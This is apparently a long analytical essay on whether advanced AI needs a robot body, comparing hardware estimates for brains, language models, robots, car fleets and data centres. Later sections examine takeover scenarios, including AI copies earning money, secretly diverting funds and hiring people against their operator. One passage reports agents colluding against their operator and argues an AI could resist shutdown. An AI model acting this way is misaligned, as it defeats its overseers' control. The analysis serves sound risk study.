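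Brooks (1990) proposed in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output would not be enough. His robots kept no central model of their surroundings because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date.

One of them, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and added the forces together to choose a direction. The next layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds, and the third steered the robot toward distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, ran a three-layer program on a chip with only 256 logic gates.

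This argument implies that a system trained on text should learn little about meaning. Language models have clearly learned more than that. Brooks concedes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that they handle language and general questions better than anyone expected, without the experience of the world that everyone had thought necessary. He also complains that they still make things up. Their lack of contact with the world might explain this, but so might other things, and these errors haven't stopped models from completing long programming tasks.

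Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs grounding but that a body is only one way to get it. Leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, which connects some words to what cameras and microphones record.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) takes the opposite view, hypothesising that general intelligence needs a body, partly because the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have one. But those agents also all have cells and a common ancestor, so the pattern doesn't show that bodies are the cause. The paper also suggests that a body may separate "actual" general intelligence from the "simulated" kind that language models may already show. This distinction makes little difference to the prediction, because a system that designs sound bridges does an engineer's work whether its intelligence is actual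 or simulated.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds good evidence that human concepts are rooted in sensing and moving, but not enough to show that a system needs a body to be generally intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes a similar view, which seems the most reasonable one. It argues that the body is essential to understanding human intelligence, but that intelligence in general shouldn't be defined as requiring a particular kind of body.

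Brooks's early work may not have been mainly about bodies. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, points out that every robot has a body, including the traditional ones that Brooks criticised. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni also replied to Brooks in 1993 that software agents could do the same job as robots. Müller concludes that Brooks's real innovation, in his papers of 1990 and 1991, was to remove central control, so that no part of the robot collects all the information and decides what to do.

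This is central control within one agent, which is compatible with any arrangement of hardware or ownership. The control program for the robot Allen ran on a separate computer. Müller cites a standard textbook's complaints that robots built this way struggle to combine sensor readings over time, are hard to give new tasks and become hard to understand as the parts multiply. Commercial robots therefore usually use this approach only for a bottom layer of reflexes, with planning above it.

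### Do causes have to be learned by intervening?

A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Suppose that storms come on 10 per cent of days, and on 80 per cent of the days when the needle is low. Then

P(storm | needle is low) = 0.8

P(storm | do(needle is low)) = 0.1

where "do" means that somebody sets the needle by hand. Records of an untouched barometer give only the first number. To find the second, an observer has to move the needle or know something else about how barometers work.

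Supporters of embodied AI think children learn about causes by moving things. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, draw on the psychologist Linda Smith's hypothesis that thinking develops through constant interaction with the physical world, as when infants learn physics by handling objects. They call embodied AI one of the most viable routes to AGI. They also cite Turing as believing that true machine intelligence must develop this way, but Turing's claims in the passages Brooks quotes are weaker.

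If the argument is right, a bodiless system should be able to repeat what people already know about causes but do badly at discovering new ones. There are two reasons to doubt this. Text contains the results of many experiments, so a model can read that barometers don't cause storms. An AI agent can also intervene without a body, for example by changing one line of a program and running it again.

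ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability in simulated environments without instructions. The AI has to try actions to find out what they do and what its goal is. People can solve every environment, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. That gap looked like good evidence for the argument.

Six months later, the case that discovering causes takes a physical body looked much weaker. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects any developer's model to the test in the same way. It scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, and even that is hard to explain if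 a body is necessary. The test's environments are far tidier than a kitchen, though, so the result is little evidence that a model without a body could learn how wet plates slip.

Advocates of world models make a related argument. A world model predicts the result of each possible action, so that an AI can compare plans before it acts. Ma and Narayanan cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the view that agents could build such models by acting in physics simulations, which they call virtual embodiment. An AI trained this way might outperform today's language models, but its "body" would be a program running on accelerators. A developer could run thousands of these bodies in one building, so the claim about data centres would still hold even if language models could not lead to general intelligence.

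### Do goals come from bodily needs?

Another argument for bodies is that animals' needs to eat, keep warm and avoid injury give them reasons to learn and act, so an AI without such needs would have no goals of its own. Turing admitted that even his robot would have no contact with "food, sex, sport". *What General Intelligence Requires* makes a more cautious version of the argument, based on scarcity. Human minds developed under tight limits on energy and time, while AI systems have had relatively abundant computing. The paper leaves open whether these systems therefore lack something essential to general intelligence or are a different kind of intelligence.

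The argument predicts that systems without bodies will be passive and stop when nobody tells them what to do next. Current agents usually need somebody to start them, but they can then pursue a task for hours. The OpenAI agents that METR studied even worked together against their operator's intentions. Training that reinforces successful attempts seems to be enough to make a system persistent.

It is harder to say whether such a system has goals of its own, but the answer may matter less for safety than it seems. An AI that wants nothing for itself could still have a reason to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its assigned task. The absence of hunger or fear is therefore only weak reassurance.

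### Is the data centre a body?

Korecki and Carissimo (2026) argue in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* that modern AI is embodied and that the data centre is its primary body. The walls separate inside from outside, as skin does. Cooling keeps the temperature between 18 and 27°C, electricity takes the place of food, and technicians replace worn parts one at a time.

The paper also describes where the comparison between a data centre and an animal's body fails. An antelope's mind runs only in its own body, but a program can run in any suitable data centre, so no single data centre is uniquely its body. This is the "many-body problem" in the paper's title. An animal's nervous system works to keep the animal alive, whereas a data centre has no desires and runs whatever computation people pay for. A data centre also can't reproduce without human help.

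Brooks wanted the system to learn by sensing and acting. Counting the data centre as a body would give an advanced AI a body without making it a robot, but it wouldn't meet that requirement. A language model normally learns nothing from the thermometers in its own building. The arguments about meaning, causes and goals also depend on what a body does, so calling the building a body doesn't answer them either.

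The comparison is more useful for thinking about what the AI depends on. A system that needs electricity, cooling and spare parts is vulnerable to losing any of them. But if it can move to another building, it can survive losing one. Korecki and Carissimo overstate how easy this would be when they describe every data centre as equally good. In principle any computer can run any program, but many data centres lack the linked accelerators that a leading model needs.

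### Moravec's paradox and physical skill

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that sensing and movement have been evolving for far longer than abstract thought, and that people sense and move without being able to describe how they do it.

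Brooks used the same history in 1990, dating vertebrates to about 550 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple" once a creature can sense and act.

Moravec's paradox, that physical skill is harder for machines than intellectual work, is better evidence for a bodiless first system than against one. It implies that AI should master intellectual work first, which is roughly what has happened. If reasoning had to be built on physical skill, capable robots should have come first. They didn't, and language models can write programs without being able to open a door.

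Brooks considered whether AI researchers could skip the physical stage and start with symbols. He rejected the idea because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was evidence about how to control robots, but it didn't show that a system needs a robot to reason. Evolution had to start with bodies because it had nothing else to work with, but today's developers can start with the enormous written record left by people who had bodies.

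The record leaves out much of what people sense through their hands. Brooks describes an experiment from Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

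Brooks argues that robots lack the right data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after people spent decades or centuries finding ways to record and transmit them, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch. The robot makers Figure and Tesla have been trying to teach robots mainly from videos of people at work, which show where fingers go but not how hard they press. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, estimates that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for lighting a match.

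The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match, so the task is possible without touch at the fingertips. But she could still see, she could feel the forces in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. A robot trained on video has none of that practice.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says that no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around nearly all American homes, with their steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He says the homes in company videos are more like film sets. He also knows of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet, even if it does only one of these tasks. He describes no advance in robotics like GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3.

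This is an expert's judgement of demonstrations, with no success rates to compare with the 62.7 per cent. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he has had to persuade investors who prefer humanoids. But he has scored his own predictions in public since 2018, and his businesses have put tens of millions of cleaning robots into homes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. It is hard to be confident that far ahead, and Brooks admits that language models surprised him.

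Driverless taxis are further along, but they still need people when something unusual happens. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. However, some sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the backlog left cars waiting in the road, which helped block the streets.

Developers are now training models on data from robots' own movements. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites OpenVLA and pi-0, which learn from camera images, written instructions and the robot's actions together. The paper calls this a real advance, but says these systems learn language before they learn to control a body, the reverse of how a child develops. They need data from robots to learn physical work, and they don't show that general intelligence had to start with a body.

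Pooling data from many robots could make the shortage of data less serious than it looks. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 105,000 hours interacting with the physical world by the age of 18. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record as many hours in just over five days. Those hours would be less useful if the robots repeated a few tasks or had poor sensors, and someone would first have to build hands that can feel. More computing power alone would not solve either problem.

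The data would probably go to a large data centre. Jiang and colleagues, who favour the embodied route, say that training one network to turn a robot's sensor readings directly into movement takes billions of examples and thousands of accelerators, and that its main adopters are large technology companies. An AI that needed robots to become intelligent might therefore still do most of its learning in the same few places as today's language models.

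## Would robots think for themselves or be run from a data centre?

A company that trains a robot's network in a data centre still has to choose where to run it. It can load the weights onto the robot, or keep them on a server and send the robot instructions. The fourth claim in the chain is that an advanced AI will run on a server because it will be too big for a robot to carry. Whether it will be too big depends on how much hardware a single instance needs, and guesses range from one gaming computer to 10,000 top accelerators.

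### How much hardware does one instance need?

Many estimates start from the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he relies on most counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then

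10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 operations = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also assumes that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory.

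Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ would need about half an H100, and the top of his plausible range would need about 50. His outer limit of 10²¹ would need about 500,000, more than the New Carlisle site held at the end of 2025. The brain evidence therefore suggests that a small machine would probably be enough, though a whole data centre might be needed.

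Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is more confident. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for about three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known.

Byrnes takes the lower part of Carlsmith's signal count, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second, and allows one operation per signal. He argues that a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not need to imitate its cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes would cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for this reason, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ operations a second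 as a very cautious upper limit. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³.

His memory estimate is more surprising. He thinks that at least a tenth of the brain's cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, and that what one person knows of this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or a little over 10 gigabytes, and the RTX 4090 could read all of it about 100 times a second.

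In June 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word. He kept his figure of 75 per cent because he had already left room for error. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the AI would need about five of them if it required close to 100 gigabytes.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like computing, objected that graphics cards reach their full speed only when every number in a large block takes part in the calculation. Each brain cell connects to few others, so most of the numbers in such a block would be zeros. Cannell estimated that a card would need about 10¹⁷ operations a second to run a brain-sized network this way. Fetching the connections from memory would also be a bottleneck, requiring about 100 RTX 4090 graphics cards.

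Byrnes replied that GPT-3, an early large language model, seems to do at least as much thinking per operation as the brain's language areas, so the brain's huge number of synapses doesn't seem to reduce the computation it needs by much. Both arguments depend on how much useful thinking GPT-3 does compared with a piece of brain, and nobody knows how to measure that.

Today's models give a firmer starting point, although they work differently from brains. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the Chinese model of that name, lists 1.6 trillion weights, of which each token uses 49 billion. The file takes up 893 gigabytes, and the usual set-up is a group of eight data centre accelerators. NVIDIA claims that its 72-accelerator rack can give each user more than 150 tokens a second. At two operations per weight, one user's stream takes

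2 × 49 billion × 150 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per second

This figure omits some of the computation needed to attend to earlier text, but it is less than 1 per cent of an H100's peak. The model needs eight accelerators for their memory rather than their computing speed.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Memory | H100s, counting only arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 10 gigabytes, later 100 | 0.05 |
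| Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | No estimate | 0.005 to 50 |
| Carlsmith's outer limit | 10²¹ | No estimate | 500,000 |
| One stream from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 893 gigabytes | Under 0.01 |

Operators batch requests to use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. vLLM's suggested settings let up to 512 requests share the eight accelerators, although long tasks can fill the memory before that limit is reached. A single instance therefore needs all eight accelerators, but 512 running together need an average of only one sixty-fourth of an accelerator each. A robot that carries its own model always needs the full hardware for a single instance.

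The largest closed models may need more than eight accelerators. *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025) ties the practical size of a model to the memory in one tightly linked group of chips. That memory is 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes in an eight-chip Nvidia server and 14 to 20 terabytes in a 72-chip rack. A model with ten trillion one-byte weights would fit in one such rack, which has far fewer than 10,000 accelerators.

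The estimates differ so much mainly because they describe different software. Byrnes has in mind a mature program that works on the same principles as the brain, and nobody has written one. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that getting this new kind of AI from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. DeepSeek-V4-Pro already exists, but it uses hundreds of gigabytes to store far more facts than any person knows.

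Byrnes says he is most likely to be wrong if researchers miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. This seems especially likely for the first advanced AI, before anyone has had time to make it efficient. He answers that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group might find the method and get it working on the hardware it has. That could happen, but the leading models so far have come from companies with a lot of hardware.

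### What can a robot carry?

SemiAnalysis estimates that a humanoid robot has a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours and normally uses a few hundred watts. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which SemiAnalysis considers the best robot computer available, draws 40 to 130 watts and has 128 gigabytes of memory. A B200 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and a Thor does about a tenth as many.

That is more than four times Byrnes's upper limit and nearly half of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. The memory is large enough even for Byrnes's corrected figure, but a Thor reads only about 270 gigabytes a second, so reading 100 gigabytes would take over a third of a second. If Byrnes is right about the software, a robot can already run a human-level mind, or something close to one, on board.

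One Thor doesn't have enough memory for a leading language model. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone would need the memory of seven. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, which would take up 142 gigabytes at four bits each, slightly more than one Thor has.

A data centre accelerator of the B200's generation draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. SemiAnalysis writes that it would flatten a robot's battery in minutes, but its own figures give a longer time. For a robot that uses 300 watts to move,

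2 kilowatt-hours ÷ (1.3 + 0.3 kilowatts) = 1.25 hours

The same robot would run for about 4.7 hours with a Thor at full power. An hour and a quarter is still too short for most work, and the cooling equipment would add weight. However, these limits come from the size of a humanoid. A parked electric car with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery could power the same accelerator for more than two days, and an excavator could power it from its engine.

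Robot models are much smaller than language models. SemiAnalysis puts most of the leading ones at 5 to 14 billion weights, while the leading language models have trillions. It says this is because language-model developers train the best model they can and then work out how to run it, whereas robot makers choose the hardware first and design a model to fit. Robot makers work this way because they have to pay for a computer in every robot, and the robot has to respond quickly.

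This can't be the whole explanation. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 has five billion weights, which would take up 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. A Thor's memory could hold twelve copies, but the company runs the model on a remote H100. A shortage of data has also held robot models back, and SemiAnalysis regards it as an open question whether making them larger will help as it did for language models.

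Speed is a tighter limit than memory. Nvidia's DreamZero, with 14 billion weights, generates a short video of what is about to happen and works out the robot's movements from it. Each prediction can take several passes through the model. DreamZero needed two GB200 accelerators, which together have roughly 20 times the computing power of one Thor, to produce about seven predictions a second. A Thor would therefore take about three seconds per prediction, and a cup could roll off a table in that time.

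### How do robots divide the work?

Many general-purpose robots split control into layers that run at different speeds:

1. The robot's cameras record the scene, and special-purpose circuits compress each frame.
2. A large planning model works out what is in the scene and what the robot should do next, a few times a second.
3. A small action model turns the latest plan into motor commands, hundreds of times a second. It doesn't wait for the next plan.
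4. Simple safety programs on the robot can override both models, for instance to stop an arm that meets unexpected resistance.
5. When a new plan arrives, the action model switches to it.

The fast layers have to be on the robot or very near it. At 200 commands a second, there are five milliseconds between commands, and a signal takes that long just to travel through 500 kilometres of fibre and back. A planner that updates five times a second has 200 milliseconds between updates, so it can be much further away.

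SemiAnalysis tested remote planning by running DreamZero on a single B300, a newer Nvidia accelerator. Each prediction gives a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot stalls if the next prediction takes longer than that to arrive. With seven robots sharing the B300, 99 per cent of predictions arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot stalled. SemiAnalysis got this speed by cutting the model down to one pass per prediction, but did not check that robots would still do their tasks well. One B300 may therefore support fewer than seven robots in practice.

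Figure runs its Helix model entirely on board its robots. When Figure introduced Helix in February 2025, it said Helix combined a planning model with seven billion weights and an action model with 80 million.

| System | Where the planning runs | Stated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, 2025 version | On the robot | 7 to 9 plans and 200 motor commands a second |
| DreamZero | Two remote GB200s | About 7 predictions a second |
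| DreamZero, simplified | One B300 shared by seven robots | 99 per cent of answers within 1.16 seconds |

Layered control therefore doesn't need a remote computer. Helix's planner doesn't have to generate video, so it can plan about as often as DreamZero does on data centre hardware. These speeds show how quickly each system responds, but not which one works better.

The SemiAnalysis test assumed a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, with the server on the same premises as the robots, but its results leave room for a longer one. The slowest one per cent of answers began at 1.16 seconds, well inside the 1.6-second limit, and a data centre 2,000 kilometres away would add at least 20 milliseconds of signal delay. The wireless link at the robot's end is a bigger problem than distance, because its delays vary and switching between access points can briefly use up the whole allowance. A robot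 that follows a plan more than a second old would also need an on-board program to notice a child stepping in front of it.

If the link drops, the action model can continue with the last plan it received, which in DreamZero's case lasts 1.6 seconds at most. Timers on the robot track the age of the latest message, and once the message is too old, the robot ignores it and switches to a simple control program. A wheeled robot can brake and wait, but a humanoid has to keep its balance, so some of its control must always run on the robot.

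A robot with its own small planner could keep working without the data centre, though less skilfully, because it can run only a small model. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno, 2026) surveys designs that put small language models near the robots and large ones in the cloud. It also describes swarms, in which each robot communicates with its neighbours and the group can continue in a reduced form when its connection to outside systems is unreliable.

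The survey also includes a middle tier of local computers, each of which may control several robots in one area. A B300 in a factory's server room would be part of this tier. If most companies choose this arrangement, robots will be the remote tools predicted in the fourth claim, but the computers controlling them will be in thousands of factories and warehouses instead of a few large data centres.

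Sharing an accelerator saves hardware only if enough robots use it. SemiAnalysis estimates that making one data centre accelerator takes as much chip-making capacity as making about seven on-board computers, and as much memory-making capacity as making about five. Seven robots shared a B300 in the DreamZero test, so sharing would save almost no chip-making capacity, although a Thor couldn't run DreamZero fast enough anyway. Models that produce movements without generating video allow true batching, so one accelerator could serve many more robots.

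SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia and Google DeepMind will probably run heavy planning in the cloud, while smaller companies whose robots do narrow jobs in tidy places may run everything on board at first. More varied work requires a larger planner, which favours remote computing for robots that can do many kinds of work, and these would be the most useful to an advanced AI.

### How many robots could one site direct?

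Suppose a million robots each carry a 100-watt computer:

1,000,000 × 100 watts = 100 megawatts

That is about a tenth of what the largest data centre draws. If each computer were as fast as a Thor, together they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or 15 per cent of Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2. Matching that site would take between six and seven million such robots, and they would still be linked only wirelessly.

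A site with 300,000 accelerators could instead run the robots' minds remotely. The number it could direct depends on how many accelerators each robot needs:

300,000 ÷ 1 = 300,000 robots

300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30 robots

Byrnes raises the second case because it would undermine a scenario he finds plausible, in which an AI with one server and one robot builds a second robot from scrap, and then many more. Ten thousand H100s could do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. The case is pessimistic, but it is within Carlsmith's outer limit.

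Estimates based on present hardware fall between and above these two numbers. If every robot needed a whole 72-accelerator rack, the site could direct about 4,200 robots. If all the site's accelerators were B300s and each served seven robots, as in the DreamZero test, it could direct 2.1 million.

Byrnes also notes that one AI could direct several robots if a simpler autopilot handled the basic movements and passed only hard decisions to the AI. If each robot needed the large model 1 per cent of the time and the requests were evenly spread, the site could direct 3,000 robots in the worst case instead of 30. Waymo's cars already use human staff in this role, and during the San Francisco power cut, too many cars requested help at once, which caused a backlog.

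### Could a fleet of cars replace the data centre?

Cars can carry more computing than humanoids, and they stand idle for most of the day. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that a future fleet of 100 million cars, each with a kilowatt of computing, would have 100 gigawatts in total. That is roughly a hundred times what the largest data centre draws. The hardware would already have power and cooling, and car buyers would have paid for it. This is probably the strongest objection to the idea that advanced AI must run in a few large buildings.

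Ten million cars, each with the computing power of a Thor, would together match about 2.3 million H100s, 50 per cent more than Colossus 2. Running a 100-watt computer for 20 hours while the car is parked would use 2 kilowatt-hours, less than 3 per cent of a 75-kilowatt-hour battery. Musk's one-kilowatt computer would use more than a quarter of the battery in the same time, so the owner would have to plug the car in. Most cars on the road today have much weaker computers than either.

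The links between the cars are the main problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about ten such cars to hold its weights and leave room for users' conversations. Like a chain of ten volunteers' machines, they could generate at most about five tokens a second for each user, compared with the 150 NVIDIA claims for its rack. The chain would also need spare copies of every part of the model, because cars would drop out when people drove them away. Training a leading model this way would be harder still.

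None of this matters for a model that fits in one car. Ten million cars could run ten million separate instances that would hardly need to communicate. Such a fleet would be good at doing many independent jobs, such as reading documents or generating practice attempts for training, but bad at running a single large model at high speed.

As with driverless taxis, the fleet would in practice have a single operator if the manufacturer chose the software. Owners might object to lending out their batteries, but they wouldn't decide what the AI did. The fleet is therefore a counterexample to the claim about buildings, but only a weak challenge to the claim about central control. Musk doesn't seem to see the fleet as a substitute for data centres, since his company SpaceXAI kept expanding Colossus 2.

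### How long would "first" last?

The hardware needed for a given ability keeps shrinking, so an AI that fills a rack when it first appears may later fit in a robot. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures ability per weight, which it calls density. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the original study fitted the trend to 29 models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. If that continues,

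weights needed after *t* months = weights needed now × 2^(−*t* ÷ 3.3)

In ten months, a model with 200 billion weights would be as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. At four bits per weight, the smaller model would fit in a Thor's memory. In just under two years, a model with 14 billion weights, the same number as DreamZero, would match DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These dates are optimistic, because part of what a model learns doesn't seem to compress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 models with public weights, released between September 2023 and June 2026, could recall. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from no change, while the density trend would predict 1.29 points. Newer small models therefore reason better than older ones without recalling more facts. This would seriously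 handicap an AI that had to answer chemistry questions without reference books, but it matters less for a robot that can look things up or whose job is to stack shelves.

Prices suggest a slightly slower trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, including the effects of better hardware and economic forces as well as better software. By comparison, a density that doubles every 3.3 months would by itself cut the number of weights needed twelvefold in a year. If hardware needs fell as fast as prices have, Byrnes's worst case of 10,000 accelerators per robot would fall to one in about four to six years.

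Some of the saving comes from running models more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

A smaller model helps other people only if they can get one. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, follow fairly closely behind closed ones. Epoch AI compares them on its Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the index since January 2026. The lag is longer on some skills, such as cyberattack and defence, where it is six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about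 seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test closer to a robot's work.

The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it also warned that developers can tune models to the tests.

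If these patterns held for advanced AI, it might need a large data centre for only a year or so before a model with similar abilities could run on a desktop computer, and perhaps in a robot soon after. The delay could be much longer if developers decided that such a model was too dangerous to publish, or if a government stopped them from publishing it. Physical skill might also take longer, since a small language model that reasons well still has no way to measure how hard a robot is gripping a match.

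By then the original operator would probably have a better system, which might make the copies less important, depending on which harms people fear. Byrnes argues that some harms, such as making a new pandemic, depend on what an AI can do, even if other AIs can do more. A stronger AI would prevent these harms only if its operators used it to do so, and he doubts that they would.

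## How could an AI in a data centre get robots, labour and materials?

An advanced AI in a data centre could get physical work done by paying or persuading people, operating existing machines, or having new robots built. This would be far easier with its operator's help. A company can openly buy factories for its AI to run, whereas an AI acting against its operator would have to find money and helpers in secret.

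### What the AI would have and what it would need

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower people, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware for more copies.

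The number depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. A hundred-day training run at the large Microsoft site that Epoch AI studied would take about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, the same computing would run

2.6 × 10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 80,000 copies for a year

If a copy needs no more than one stream from DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, about five million copies could run. In Karnofsky's scenario, human-level AI arrives around 2036, so the scenario presumably allows for much larger training runs. Eighty thousand tireless experts would make a very capable company but wouldn't rival the human population.

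Even so, they could pay for a lot of physical help. If a million copies each earned one dollar an hour, they would make $8.8 billion a year. Electricity for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $0.6 billion a year, assuming $70 per megawatt-hour. The rest would be enough to employ about 160,000 people at $50,000 a year each. In practice, a million copies selling the same services would push the price down, and so would rival models. Damon Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI already does routine translation and transcription for far less than people charge. The money would also belong to the operator, so an AI acting alone would have to divert it.

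A data centre also needs physical upkeep, and an AI without robots can't do any of it:

| What the site needs | Who provides it | Physical work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power stations, fuel suppliers and grid companies | Delivering fuel, repairing turbines and power lines |
| Cooling | Site staff and equipment makers | Fixing pumps and fans, clearing filters, stopping leaks |
| Repairs | Technicians | Finding and replacing failed accelerators, cables and power supplies |
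| New chips | Chip factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan | Running and servicing the machines, supplying chemicals and silicon |
| Transport and communications | Drivers, ports and telecoms crews | Moving parts, mending roads and fibre |

Repairs alone would keep a crew busy. Meta's Llama 3 training run had one unexpected interruption a day for roughly every 2,100 accelerators. At that rate, a site with 470,000 accelerators would have more than 200 faults a day. Many faults clear after a restart, and even if each one destroyed an accelerator, half would still work after four years. Without people, the site would probably lose its power or cooling long before it ran out of working accelerators, because a gas-fired power station needs a constant supply of fuel.

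The technicians depend on the people who make the parts, the people who mine the metal for those parts, and so on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate how soon AI could manage without all these people. Cotra, a researcher at METR, guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. Nobody seems to have counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

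### Hiring and directing people

The quickest way for an AI to get physical work done is to hire people, because they can already do manual work and the AI can pay and instruct them over the internet. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, said he expects a company with superintelligent AI to begin by paying millions of people to build factories and work in them. They would not need construction experience, because the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

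*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three stages of industrial growth. AI would first direct human workers, then fully automatic robot factories would follow, and finally nanotechnology would build things with very small machines. It argues that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

A tenfold gain looks high for a stage that depends on human workers. Perfect instructions would not make a bricklayer lay bricks much faster, so most of the gain would have to come from better machines and methods, which take time to introduce. Binder models an economy that also builds robots, and still expects total production to take several years to double. However, his model assumes 2017 production methods, so it leaves out many improvements that a very capable AI might make.

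Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that robots will replace people soon, but he thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. He thinks this will become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes that the people would refuse.

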